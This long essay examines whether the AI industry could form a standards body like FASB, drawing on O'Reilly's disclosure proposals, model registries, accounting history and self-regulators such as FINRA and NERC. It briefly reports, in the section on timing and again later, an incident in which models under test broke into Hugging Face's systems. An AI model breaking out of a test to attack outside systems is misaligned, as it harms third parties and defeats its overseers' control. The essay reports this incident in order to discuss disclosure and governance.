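# Generally accepted AI management principles: whether the AI industry can form a body to set safety standards, and what it would need

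## The proposal for generally accepted AI management principles

Generally accepted AI management principles are a proposed set of shared practices for running artificial intelligence systems, with agreed ways to measure and report them. The name comes from Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, who modelled it on generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules American companies use to prepare their financial statements. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit, writes GAAP, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, requires public companies to follow it. AI has no equivalent of FASB, but The Information reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body of their own (*Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*).

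Others had drawn on accounting before O'Reilly. The research firm Forrester, in *Generally Accepted AI Principles — “GAAIP” — Can Bridge The Trust Gap*, suggested a seal of trust that a consortium of regulators, industry associations and technology companies could issue. In 2022 SF Magazine, a periodical for management accountants, published a proposal for "Generally Accepted Algorithmic Principles". O'Reilly starts from the numbers that AI companies already collect about their own systems, whereas both earlier proposals started from lists of principles. Most of what is distinctive in his proposal follows from this starting point.

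### Terms

Six terms recur in this debate, and people use them loosely. Restaurant food safety illustrates how they differ. A cook who checks the refrigerator every morning and throws out anything warm is following a practice. A written rule that every restaurant keep chilled food at 5°C or below is a standard. The temperature on the thermometer is a measure. When the restaurant posts its temperature log by the door, it makes a disclosure. An inspector who compares the log with readings from her own thermometer conducts an audit. If the health department then fines the restaurant or closes it, that is enforcement. Any of these can exist without the next. For example, a careful cook can check the refrigerator without a written rule, and a restaurant can post a log that nobody checks, in which case the readings may be false.

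The practices of frontier developers matter most for AI safety. These are the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though legal definitions differ. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The tests, called evaluations, are structured trials of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Developers report many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (2025), an essay from the AI Disclosures Project, points out that each company chooses its own format and likens this to the state of company accounts in the 1920s.

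### Starting from what companies already measure

O'Reilly (2023) began his argument in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* with a complaint that AI principles were vague. Dozens of organizations had published such principles by mid-2023, but he observed that a company could promise to avoid unfair bias without saying what it does when the accuracy of its face recognition varies with skin color. Information from companies came out piecemeal, in research papers, on earnings calls or through whistleblowers, so nobody could compare one period with another. He argued that financial reporting would be just as useless if the standards told companies to reflect their true condition and let each of them decide what that meant.

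O'Reilly based his remedy on the history of accounting. He argued that the rules that now bind companies grew out of the books medieval merchants kept to track and manage their own trading ventures. AI developers also have their own methods for managing their models, which include training them on people's ratings of their answers, gathering data on how customers use them, attacking them to find weaknesses ("red teaming") and screening what they produce. O'Reilly concluded that regulators should begin by requiring detailed disclosure of these methods and the numbers that go with them, because without that information they will write rules that sound plausible but do not work.

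O'Reilly turned this into a program in a 2024 essay, *What Can AI Learn from Accounting Standards?* It was one of the first publications of the AI Disclosures Project, which he runs with the economist Ilan Strauss. The project reposted it a year later as *One Year Later* (2025). The essay proposed that companies share their best practices, agree on how to measure and report them, and create an organization to formalize the result. O'Reilly wanted companies to focus on the controls that managers watch and adjust as part of running the business, rather than on evaluations that serve as marketing. Some of the figures would go only to auditors and others to the public, and he thought it would take a lot of debate to decide which.

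O'Reilly's proposal covers more than safety, including the metrics a company uses to win customers and tune its products. Developers now treat a model's persuasiveness as a risk to limit, but the AI Disclosures Project notes that a company that depends on advertising would probably want more of it. The proposal includes these internal metrics because only they would reveal such a change. O'Reilly believes that social media and search companies changed in the same way while outsiders could see their financial results but not the operating decisions behind them.

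Auditors come last in O'Reilly's sequence. Several overlapping efforts to set AI standards already existed, as they had in early accounting, and he expected the AI auditing community to eventually come together and establish the organization that would develop the standards. In the previous step of his argument, however, private industry creates that organization. The difference matters because auditors earn fees from checking, while developers have to accept the result.

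A bigger difficulty with the comparison to merchants is that they lost their own money when they kept bad books, so they had every reason to measure well. A developer whose model helps a stranger attack a hospital's computers bears only part of the loss, and its internal metrics may be weakest where the public has most at stake. O'Reilly conceded in 2023 that companies' existing management methods don't cover some dangers, such as small models that anyone can run on a laptop and nobody can recall. He accepted that regulation might have to come before industry practice for irreversible steps like releasing these models. He also cited the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's point that harms to society as a whole call for longer and broader measurement than corporations usually undertake. The accounting route therefore looks promising for routine controls but much less so for rare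 disasters, where there may be no settled practice to write down.

### The case for registration

According to O'Reilly, the government's first job is to know who is building what. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that each country keep a register of models above a threshold of size and capability, set near or slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Developers would be legally required to describe, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but they would keep the models themselves. Penalties for deceptive or inadequate entries would include removal from the register.

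Removal from the registry would hurt because the plan also makes it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model. Customers would therefore ask for proof of registration, so the state would not have to find every offender itself. Hadfield and colleagues pointed out that laboratories handling dangerous pathogens, brokers and corporations already register. They proposed no requirements beyond registration at this stage. Registration would give officials some expertise and a list of responsible parties, and legislators could add duties once they knew what needed regulating.

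*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), written in collaboration with O'Reilly and Cuéllar, works out the details. Developers would register a model before deployment and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would include the computing power used in training, the origin of the data, security arrangements, evaluation results and monitoring after release. The report rules out licensing and mandatory safety standards, but backs the duty to register with fines set as a percentage of annual turnover. It also recommends that governments run the register directly, with little outsourcing. That fits the accounting model well enough, since companies register with the SEC and a private board writes the reporting rules.

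The model may not be the right thing to register. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Accounting is closer to their view than to O'Reilly's, because the duty to report falls on the company. But O'Reilly also wants to register systems because he envisions many cooperating AIs, which would need registered identities for much the same reason that websites need domain names.

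### Too early for standards

O'Reilly called for an organization to formalize best practices, but said it was too early to establish the standards themselves. The AI Disclosures Project would first collect practices from leading AI firms and learn what they were doing well, badly or not at all. By March 2025, the project wanted rules for disclosing operating metrics right away, but still thought it premature to standardize how companies report them. It argued that AI disclosure should start with a minimal set of disclosures and grow, because complex systems that work have usually grown out of simple ones. For example, the internet's simple early protocols beat a rigorous seven-layer design that most governments and the European telephone monopolies had backed.

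By 2026 the harm from waiting was easier to see. That June, with the US government restricting the release of new models, the former White House staffer Dean Ball complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including officials, could say which safety standards a company had to meet. He argued that without a standard, every request for a general release would be denied.

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, drew a different lesson a month later. OpenAI had just disclosed that models undergoing a test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz (2026) quotes Laseter's warning that AI changes too quickly for the oversight methods used for mature technologies, and that companies may hide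 failures if reporting them brings automatic punishment. He would put rapid disclosure and joint repair first. His warning challenges detailed standards more than O'Reilly's order of work, which also starts with disclosure. It also applies to enforcement, since a body that punishes every reported fault may soon receive very few reports.

### What the project did next

The foreword to the reposted essay, looking back on the first year, says that the project still believed in the idea but "didn't get very far initially" because it struggled to find a standard language for so young a technology. Accounting has had this trouble too. In *The 1970 Law That Solves AI’s Legitimacy Crisis*, Andrews (2026), a business professor with an accounting background, notes that "operating" still means different things on an income statement and a statement of cash flows. Accountants set standards despite their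 imperfect vocabulary, but they had a much older body of practice to describe.

Two discoveries changed the direction of the work. The first was telemetry, the logs and other monitoring data that software companies record automatically to keep their services running. Companies already had much of what a regulator might want to see, and in the AI Disclosures Project's *Year One* review, Strauss listed the use of telemetry in confidential outside audits as a topic for the following year. The second was technical protocols, the rules by which computers exchange information. For example, a browser identifies itself when it requests a web page, and the server can respond accordingly. O'Reilly came to see these signals as disclosures that prompt a response, unlike a report that sits in a regulator's files. The project was particularly interested in the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced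 to connect AI models with outside data and tools.

The project kept the accounting idea for a time. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) still gave generally accepted AI management principles as its aim. They proposed that listed companies describe their AI governance and risks every year, and report serious AI incidents to investors within four business days, on the form they already use for major events. They examined 7,856 AI-related filings on that form and found that almost all dealt with commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results. But the scheme would not have covered OpenAI and Anthropic, its most obvious targets, because they were private companies. To include them, the government would have had to reverse changes made in 2012 that let large firms raise private money without public reporting.

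By 2026 the emphasis had shifted considerably. In *The Missing Mechanisms of the Agentic Economy*, an essay on O'Reilly Media's site, O'Reilly wrote that he had hoped to get operating metrics into AI governance while there was still an appetite for regulation, but that the opportunity had been very brief. He called the failure productive. He now prefers standards that win adoption in open competition to those set by a dominant firm or a committee, though he grants that institutions will eventually have to maintain them. A FASB for AI would be such a committee. The prototypes on the AI Disclosures Project's *Missing Mechanisms for the Human+AI Economy* page, which features a keynote from October 2026, include portable memory for AI systems and a marketplace for the instructions that AI agents follow, but no reporting standard for safety practices.

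This is weak evidence against the original proposal, because the project's two directors and two researchers could ask developers about their practices but could not make them agree on anything.

### Five questions for any standard-setter

Industries from securities to chemicals have set up bodies to govern their own conduct, with very different results. Much of the difference comes from who writes the rules, who pays, who must comply, who checks, and what happens to a firm that refuses. O'Reilly's proposal is stronger on some of these points than on others.

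O'Reilly called in 2023 for an independent standards body, and a year later for one founded by industry or auditors. The two can be compatible only if the founders give up control. He doesn't say in either essay how the body would be funded, and funding is one of the simplest ways for an industry to control its standard-setter. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* as members of the board that Meta set up to review its content decisions. They argue that an overseer needs control over its own membership and funds that the company cannot take back after an unwelcome ruling.

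Financial reporting duties fall mainly on listed companies, but O'Reilly thought AI disclosure should probably extend to much smaller companies. Private auditors with privileged access to a company's records would check the disclosures, and regulators would enforce the standards.

Voluntary schemes tend to be weakest when a developer refuses to cooperate. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a 2026 memo from a Washington think tank, objects that under voluntary testing a developer "can walk away at any time". The law can deter refusal, and the registry would have done so severely, by making it illegal to use an unregistered model. Customers can deter it too. O'Reilly's example is Underwriters Laboratories, the non-profit that certifies electrical devices. He notes that no law requires its mark, but manufacturers widely seek it because buyers trust it.

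## How American accounting got a standard-setter

In the 1920s neither the law nor investors put much pressure on American companies to explain their accounts. Blough recalled in *Development of Accounting Principles in the United States* (1967) that managers kept the books mainly for their own use, long after English law had recognized investors' interest in the accounts. No federal agency regulated what listed companies reported, and state laws rarely required companies to send shareholders audited statements.

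The accountants first organized because they feared the government would act without them. In 1926 the Harvard economist William Ripley attacked corporate reporting in *The Atlantic* and called on the Federal Trade Commission to intervene. According to Zeff's *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* (2021), George O. May, senior partner of the audit firm Price, Waterhouse & Co., wanted to head off a government takeover of accounting. May persuaded the American Institute of Accountants, one of the profession's two main national bodies, to offer to help the New York Stock Exchange improve company reports, but the Exchange declined. It became more receptive after the crash of October 1929. By then J. M. B. Hoxsey, the Exchange official who took up the matter, was worried that companies accounted for the same kind of transaction in different ways.

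### The talks with the stock exchange

The Institute set up a committee of senior partners from the six largest audit firms, chaired by May. In September 1932 the committee sent the Exchange a 15-page letter proposing that all listed companies accept five broad principles. One was that a company should not count unrealized gains as income. The committee said the principles had already won fairly general acceptance, but Zeff notes that it meant some of them to correct abuses of the 1920s.

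Beyond these five principles, May opposed making companies use uniform methods. Under the committee's plan, each company would choose its own methods, list them for shareholders on request, and apply them consistently from year to year. AI developers' safety frameworks are similar today, in that each developer writes its own and commits to following it. Hoxsey was less comfortable with so much variety, but the accountants' approach prevailed.

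The committee also recommended that auditors say whether a company's accounts followed "accepted principles of accounting", a phrase that later became "generally accepted accounting principles". In 1934 the Institute published its correspondence with the Exchange, and Blough considered this the first milestone in the development of American accounting principles.

### Disclosure becomes compulsory

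Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The two laws required financial statements from listed companies and from most companies that sold securities to the public. The 1934 act also created the SEC and gave listed companies until July 1, 1935, to register with it.

More than 2,500 companies filed in the first half of 1935. Each gave at least three years of income figures, in more detail than most had ever published, and anyone could buy copies for ten cents a page. Analysts, bankers and financial journalists compared the filings and discovered how much the accounting methods of well-known companies differed. Blough credited these comparisons with much of the later interest in accounting principles. Within months, the law had achieved the main aim of the Exchange's voluntary plan, which had never gone fully into effect.

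The securities laws also gave the SEC power to prescribe accounting methods, and by late 1936 the commissioners were arguing about whether to use it. Two of them, both lawyers, wanted the SEC to issue principles that every company had to follow. Blough, who was then the SEC's chief accountant, thought the job belonged to the accountants who dealt with these problems every day. He also argued that the SEC had neither the time nor the resources for it, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Substantial Authoritative Support*. Still, at the Institute's anniversary meeting in the fall of 1937, he warned the members that the SEC would reduce the differences in accounting practice if they did not.

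In April 1938 the SEC, still divided, announced that it would presume a company's financial statements to be misleading if they rested on principles without "substantial authoritative support", even if a footnote explained the methods. A company whose method had such support could keep it and disclose it despite the SEC's disagreement, unless the SEC had already published a contrary position. This let the Institute provide the required support by recommending methods, while the SEC kept final authority.

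The arrangement also suited the SEC. It saved money and staff, and the accountants would take the first round of criticism for unpopular rules, as the SEC Historical Society's *The Partnership is Encouraged* points out. But a regulator that lets others take the criticism may also be slow to defend them, which became a serious problem for the accountants in the 1960s.

### The Committee on Accounting Procedure

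The Institute responded in 1938 by expanding a three-member committee into a 21-member Committee on Accounting Procedure, which could issue statements on accounting principles without a vote of the membership. Several large audit firms had come up with the idea and shared the cost of the committee's first years equally. They reasoned that whatever they agreed on would become the accepted principles, because they audited so many of the companies registered with the SEC.

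At its first meeting the committee considered writing a comprehensive statement of accounting principles. Members estimated that this could take five years and feared that the SEC would lose patience and write its own rules. They decided instead to settle the most pressing disputes one at a time, an approach they called putting out brush fires.

The committee published 51 bulletins before the Institute replaced it in 1959. Blough thought the bulletins did a great deal to improve practice. Robert Sprouse, an accounting professor, and Detlev Vagts, a law professor, were more critical. Their 1965 review, *The Accounting Principles Board and Differences and Inconsistencies in Accounting Practice*, found that the bulletins dealt with unrelated problems and often accepted two or more methods for identical transactions in identical circumstances. The bulletins were also only recommendations. The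 Institute's members had voted in 1934 to make six rules binding, but an auditor could disregard anything else the committee published.

The SEC's policy did not compel much agreement either. A leading authority of the time listed places where an accountant could look for "substantial authoritative support", including common business practice, the views of bankers, textbooks, articles and expert testimony. Sprouse and Vagts remarked that with so many sources, almost every method would have some support, so an auditor only had to decide whether that support was substantial.

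The largest audit firms, known as the Big Eight, also disagreed among themselves. *The Work of the Special Committee on Research Program* (Zeff, 2001) describes strong philosophical differences between several of them that impeded the committee's work. The firms had expected a principle to become generally accepted once they agreed on it, so when they disagreed, the committee had few other ways to get one accepted.

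### The Accounting Principles Board

The Institute, by now called the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, tried to fix these faults with a new body, the Accounting Principles Board. It began in 1959 with 18 members and later had 21. Most were practicing accountants who kept their jobs, and each of the Big Eight had a seat. The Board had a permanent research staff, circulated drafts for comment, and needed a two-thirds majority to issue an opinion.

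Under the Board's charter, researchers would first work out the basic postulates and broad principles of accounting, and the Board would then derive its rulings from them. The researchers published their two studies in 1961 and 1962, but the Board shelved both as too radically different from existing practice. Andrew Barr, the SEC's chief accountant, objected that the second study described what its authors thought accounting principles should be rather than what they were.

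In 1963 the Board instead commissioned an inventory of principles already in use. Sprouse was not a neutral critic, since he had co-written the second of the shelved studies. But he and Vagts fairly objected that shelving them left the Board to rule on hard new questions without any agreed definition of income, assets or liabilities. One of these questions arrived in the fall of 1962, within months of the decision to shelve the studies.

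### The investment tax credit, 1962 to 1971

In 1962 Congress created a tax credit to encourage companies to buy equipment. The credit was generally worth 7% of the purchase price, so a company that bought a $1 million machine could take $70,000 off its tax bill. The accountants had to decide when the company should count this saving as profit.

Suppose the machine will last ten years and the company would otherwise earn $500,000 a year. If the company treats the credit as a tax cut, it adds the full $70,000 to its first-year profit and reports $570,000, followed by $500,000 in each of the next nine years. If it treats the credit as a discount on the machine, it spreads the benefit over the machine's life and reports $507,000 every year. The ten-year total is the same, but first-year profit is 12% higher when the credit is treated as a tax cut.

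These figures fit the law from 1964 on. The original act was less generous because it made the company subtract the credit from the machine cost it could deduct from its taxable income. The company in the example would have lost $70,000 of deductions over ten years. At the 52% tax rate of the time, it would have paid $36,400 more in tax, reducing the credit's value to $33,600.

The accountants who wanted to count the benefit immediately proposed to add 48% of the credit to first-year profit and hold back the other 52% to meet the later taxes, as Barr explained in *Accounting Treatment of Investment Tax Credit on Corporate Financial Statements* (1963). The company in the example would have added $33,600 in the first year, compared with $3,360 a year after tax if it spread the benefit. At that stage both the Board and the SEC rejected adding the whole $70,000 to profit at once, except in regulated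 industries.

In December 1962, less than two months after the act became law, the Board published its ruling that companies should spread the credit over the life of the equipment. The 14-to-6 vote met the two-thirds requirement, but the six dissenters included the representatives of four Big Eight firms. Three of those firms announced that they would not follow the opinion, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Investment Credit Fiasco*. Business and government also protested that the credit would encourage less investment if companies couldn't show the benefit in their profits right away.

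On January 10, 1963, the SEC announced that it would accept either method. In theory, an auditor who approved the method the Board had rejected still had to justify the departure and consider mentioning it in the audit report. By June, Barr knew of only one report that had mentioned it. Auditors generally ignored the Board's choice and gave a clean report whichever method the company used.

The Board gave way in March 1964. It still preferred to spread the credit, but declared the alternative acceptable and explained that the authority of its opinions depended on their general acceptability. Board member Leonard Spacek dissented angrily, complaining that neither the Board nor the SEC had shown any concern for the investor. He thought they had approved the kind of accounting that brought on the crisis of 1929.

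Later that year the Institute required auditors to make sure readers learned of any material departure from a Board opinion. Sprouse and Vagts called this the most significant result of the Board's first six years. But under the new rule, a method could have substantial authoritative support even if the Board had ruled against it, so companies could still depart from the Board's opinions if the departure was disclosed.

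The requirement also applied to the old committee's bulletins, so the Board had to review them quickly and decided to accept practices already in use that conflicted with them. For example, the committee had considered three ways of accounting for the leftover costs of bonds that a company paid off and replaced with new ones. It had called one method preferable, one acceptable and one unacceptable, but the Board accepted all three in 1965.

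The Board tried again to impose a single method for the tax credit in 1967 and 1971, and failed both times. Congress ended the matter in the *Revenue Act of 1971*, which restored the credit after a break and barred federal agencies from requiring a taxpayer to use any particular method of accounting for it in financial reports. The taxpayer only had to disclose its method and use it consistently, unless the Treasury agreed to a change. May's committee had proposed the same approach for accounting in general in 1932.

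Charles Horngren, who served on the Board for five years, said in 1972 that its real trouble was having no assurance of support from the SEC, and that people were wrong to blame it for timidity. He compared the SEC and the Board to top and lower management. John Burton, the SEC's chief accountant, replied that the relationship was a legitimate partnership. The tax credit dispute strongly supports Horngren. About three weeks after the Board issued its opinion, the SEC announced that companies could ignore it, which a partner would hardly have done. But the SEC was not solely to blame, because half of the Big Eight had already voted against the opinion, and members who still worked for audit firms were judging methods that their own clients would have to use.

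### FASB replaces the Board

By 1970 the Institute was under pressure to replace the Board. It turned to a study group under Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, and in 1972 adopted the group's recommendation to create the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). FASB began work in 1973 as a full-time body outside the Institute, with much better resources than its predecessors. Zeff believes the SEC came to respect the new board as a more professional standard-setter.

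FASB also had firmer backing from the start. In December 1973 the SEC formally recognized its standards as authoritative unless the SEC decided otherwise, and said it would treat contrary practices as lacking authoritative support. This closed the gap the Institute had left in 1964. Also in 1973, the Institute adopted an ethics rule that barred members from certifying that accounts followed GAAP if the accounts departed from a FASB standard, except in unusual circumstances where following the standard would make them misleading. An audit firm could no longer announce, as three had in 1962, that it wouldn't follow a rule.

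Today the independent trustees of the Financial Accounting Foundation, FASB's parent organization, appoint FASB's seven members and oversee its work. Members usually serve five-year terms and can be reappointed once. They work full-time and must cut ties with their former employers, so a former audit partner cannot advise the firm's clients on a standard while helping to write it. Before adopting a standard, FASB publishes a draft for public comment and often holds roundtable discussions. FASB has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. Outside auditors check whether companies follow its standards, and the SEC enforces them.

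Congress gave this arrangement a firmer legal basis in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. The act lets the SEC recognize a private body's standards as "generally accepted" if the body meets certain criteria. Most of its trustees must have had no association with a public accounting firm for at least two years. It must have procedures for changing its standards promptly by majority vote. It must also consider whether its standards keep up with changes in business and how far they should converge with international ones. Finally, the SEC must find that the body can help it protect investors. In April 2003 the SEC (2003) concluded that FASB and its parent met these criteria.

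The act also changed how FASB is funded. FASB had previously relied in part on voluntary contributions from accounting firms and companies, which could withhold money if they disliked its standards. Companies that issue securities must now pay an annual fee toward its budget, even if they object to a standard. The fee cannot exceed the expenses that the law allows FASB to recover, and the SEC reviews the funding.

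Even with the levy, the government has power over FASB. The SEC expects to be told about proposed appointments to FASB and its parent and to give its views, though the trustees make the final decision. The SEC can also refer urgent questions to FASB, reject a standard or write its own. In 2003 it said that it had rarely refused a FASB standard, partly because it wanted to support FASB's independence. One standard it refused, in 1978, covered how oil and gas companies should account for the cost of exploration.

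### Stock options

FASB's independence did not protect it from Congress. In the early 1990s, FASB tried to change how companies accounted for stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Options are a form of pay, but companies usually recorded no expense for them. A company that paid its staff $10 million in options instead of salary could therefore report $10 million more in profit before tax.

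FASB proposed in 1993 that companies deduct the value of employee stock options from their profits. Companies fought the plan, and the Senate passed a resolution against it in 1994. FASB backed down in 1995 under pressure from both, as Zeff recounts. It encouraged companies to deduct the value but allowed them to report it in a footnote instead.

This time the SEC responded by strengthening the standard-setter. In 1996 its chair, Arthur Levitt, pressed FASB's parent to change the makeup of its board, and the parent agreed to appoint more trustees with no special interest in the outcome of FASB's standards. In 2004 FASB finally made companies deduct the cost of options, again over heavy opposition.

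FASB has won some other disputes since 1973 and lost others. Banks forced it to weaken a standard on the market value of securities in 1993, but they failed to stop one on derivatives in 1997. In 2020 Congress twice postponed a requirement on how companies record expected credit losses. FASB's legal status and guaranteed income have not prevented such defeats but have helped it survive them. The Accounting Principles Board, by contrast, never recovered its authority over the tax credit.

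### Did the accountants codify settled practice?

O'Reilly sees this history as a model for AI. He writes that after 1929, accountants standardized methods that businesses had developed over centuries, and that the securities laws left the details of disclosure to the accountants.

He is right that the foundations already existed. Double-entry bookkeeping was centuries old, and the 1932 letter invoked principles that already had some acceptance. Compulsory disclosure was also useful long before companies agreed on their methods, because the filings of 1935 showed investors and accountants where those methods differed.

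But the laws gave the SEC, not the accountants, the power to decide the details. The SEC let the accountants set standards first only in 1938, after a long internal quarrel and an explicit threat. This matters for AI because the accountants had a strong reason to cooperate. They expected the government to write the standards if they failed to.

The bigger problem with O'Reilly's reading is that accountants had not settled many of the most important questions. They tolerated rival methods for 35 years after the SEC's decision, and sometimes added to the list of acceptable ones. They tried twice to write down existing practice. In 1938 the Institute published a study of accounting principles by three professors, which a foundation connected with the audit firm Haskins & Sells had requested and paid for. The Accounting Principles Board's inventory appeared in 1965. Blough said the 1938 study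 did little, if anything, to narrow the differences in practice, though it made readers aware of how many there were. Soon after the inventory came out, Sprouse and Vagts saw no sign of how the Board would use it to narrow them either.

O'Reilly's plan to collect best practices from AI developers would probably produce a similar catalogue. It would be well worth having, because outsiders would learn where developers agree and where one is doing much less than the others. But somebody would still have to choose between the methods, and developers whose methods were rejected would have to accept the choice. In accounting, the SEC and the profession solved this problem, to the extent they did, by giving one body their exclusive backing rather than by collecting more examples.

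A defender of O'Reilly could reply that uniformity is overrated. Companies kept raising money from the public throughout those decades, so imperfect standards combined with compulsory disclosure were clearly useful. That seems right, and it supports starting with disclosure in AI as well. But the argument is weaker where one developer's poor practices could harm people who never chose to deal with it, since an investor who distrusts a company's accounts can refuse to buy its shares.

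### What AI shares with early accounting

The clearest similarity is that outsiders have too little information. Before 1935 investors often did not know which accounting methods a company had used to calculate its profits, and AI developers still largely decide what to reveal about how they test and control their models.

Public shocks have often moved accounting forward, and AI has had them too. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, suggested in *Financial Assurance* (2024) that accounting had useful lessons for AI and that accounting's system of oversight had proved relatively effective. In a comment to the agency, the accounting firm PwC called the whole system "a child of crisis", shaped by the crash of 1929 and then by Enron. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 showed that AI models could do serious damage outside the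 company that built them. But the 1929 crash cost both rich and poor investors their savings, which created far broader support for new laws than an attack on one technology company is likely to create.

Six audit firms could speak for a large share of American business in 1932, and a handful of frontier developers could do the same for advanced AI. Having so few firms makes a standards body easier to start but also easier to wreck, as the Big Eight showed in 1962. The audit firms, however, were writing rules for other companies' accounts. They also belonged to a profession with its own ethics code, which the Institute could eventually use to make its members follow FASB. A body run by AI developers would be writing rules for its own founders, with no comparable profession between them and the public.

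AI developers also have no equivalent of the long experience with bookkeeping that accountants could draw on. Even when accountants disagreed, they worked with familiar statements and recurring transactions, and a company could use the same method for years. AI developers have to describe systems that change with every new model. Accounting took more than four decades to get from the 1929 crash to FASB, which would be too slow for AI.

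Accountants also had a common unit, the dollar. Both sides in the tax credit dispute could calculate exactly how much their choice would change a company's profit. They disagreed about timing, since both methods gave the same total once the machine had worn out. If two AI developers use different tests to judge whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, there may be no common scale for comparing the results, and no later date when the results must agree.

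The most important missing condition is probably a disclosure law. Companies already had to file with the SEC when the Institute created its first standing committee on accounting principles. The SEC could refuse to accept their statements, so companies and their auditors had to care which principles counted as acceptable. American AI developers have no federal equivalent of the 1934 act. Until they do, a standards body would need some other way to give developers a reason to comply, or it could end up like May in 1926, offering help that the other side was free to decline.

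## FINRA and NERC: industry bodies whose rules have legal force

In the United States, a firm that wants to trade securities for the public has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private corporation. Stockbrokers therefore cannot turn down their standard-setter, whereas the New York Stock Exchange could and did turn down the accountants in the 1920s. FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them and punishes those who break the rules, while FASB only writes rules. Power companies are in a similar position with the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for keeping the grid running.

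FINRA and NERC are self-regulatory organizations, which *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes as private industry bodies that write and enforce rules for their industries under a government agency's supervision. The SEC supervises FINRA, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC. The rules are legally binding, and a company that objects to a punishment can appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Congress has used the same model for futures trading and horse racing, and several 2026 proposals would extend it to AI.

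### Membership, fees and the board

FINRA's legal framework comes from the Maloney Act of 1938. For decades, brokers could stay in business without joining a self-regulatory association. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983, and FINRA is now the only association a broker can join, according to *FINRA Under Fire*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel's commentary on recent lawsuits. A firm that FINRA expels therefore goes out of business.

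The industry funds FINRA through compulsory fees, so a member cannot stop paying after a decision it dislikes. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, a new fee takes effect as soon as FINRA files it with the SEC, though the SEC can suspend it within 60 days. Members can still fight over how much each of them pays. In April 2026 the companies that run the Kentucky Derby and the Belmont Stakes persuaded a federal court that horse racing's self-regulator had used an unlawful method to calculate its fees, which relied on the total prize money in each state, as Bloomberg Law's *Court Declares FTC-Approved Horse Racing Fee Framework Unlawful* (2026) reported. AI developers differ greatly in size and revenue, so they could easily have the same dispute over fees.

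A regulator funded by its industry risks being controlled by it. FINRA's main protection is its board, which had 12 public governors and 10 industry governors in July 2026, by Thomas's count. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, and industry governors must have a current or recent association with one. The public governors can outvote the industry governors if they vote together. But they depend on FINRA's staff and the industry governors for much of what they know about the business, so their majority does not guarantee a tough regulator.

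### From a draft rule to an appeal

Suppose FINRA wants brokers to call elderly customers before making large transfers from their accounts. FINRA drafts the rule and files it with the SEC, along with a short statement of its purpose. The SEC publishes the proposal and invites comments. It then has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open formal proceedings, and can extend this by up to 45 days. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publishing the proposal, or 240 days with an extension.

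Two details of this process favor FINRA. The SEC must approve any FINRA rule that is consistent with the securities laws and the SEC's own regulations, even if it would have written the rule differently. If the SEC misses its deadlines, the law treats the rule as approved. The SEC can also let a rule take effect immediately when it thinks investors or markets need protection. A similar power would be useful in AI, where a danger may appear within days of a model's release.

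Once the rule about telephone calls is in force, FINRA's examiners can check a firm's records to see whether its brokers made the calls. If they find that a firm skipped calls, FINRA's Department of Enforcement can bring a case before FINRA's hearing officers, who can impose a sanction. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court. Employees of a private corporation do all the investigating, prosecuting and judging before the appeal.

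FINRA, for example, barred Eric Smith from the securities industry for life and ordered him to pay more than $130,000 in restitution, even though he had never registered with it. Smith was the majority owner and chief executive of a company that owned a brokerage. He claimed that he did not actively manage the securities business, but he had managed debt offerings between 2010 and 2015, prepared documents for them that contained false statements and personally solicited $130,000 from investors.

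Smith lost his appeal in March 2026. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that FINRA had authority over him because he controlled a member firm, whether or not he had registered. A self-regulator for AI would need similar authority, since a developer could otherwise put its riskiest work in an affiliate that had never joined.

### How the power grid's standards became mandatory

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout cut power across much of the northeastern United States. NERC published standards for running the grid but could not enforce them. In August 2003 another blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint US-Canadian task force found that companies had violated NERC's standards and recommended that legislators make them mandatory.

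Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which told FERC to certify one organization to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC published the rules for this in February 2006 and certified NERC later that year. But FERC was not fully satisfied, and in January 2007 it ordered NERC to report every quarter on the results of its ballots on draft standards (FERC, 2007). The standards became mandatory later in 2007, almost four years after the blackout, under Order No. 693 (Energy Bar Association, 2023).

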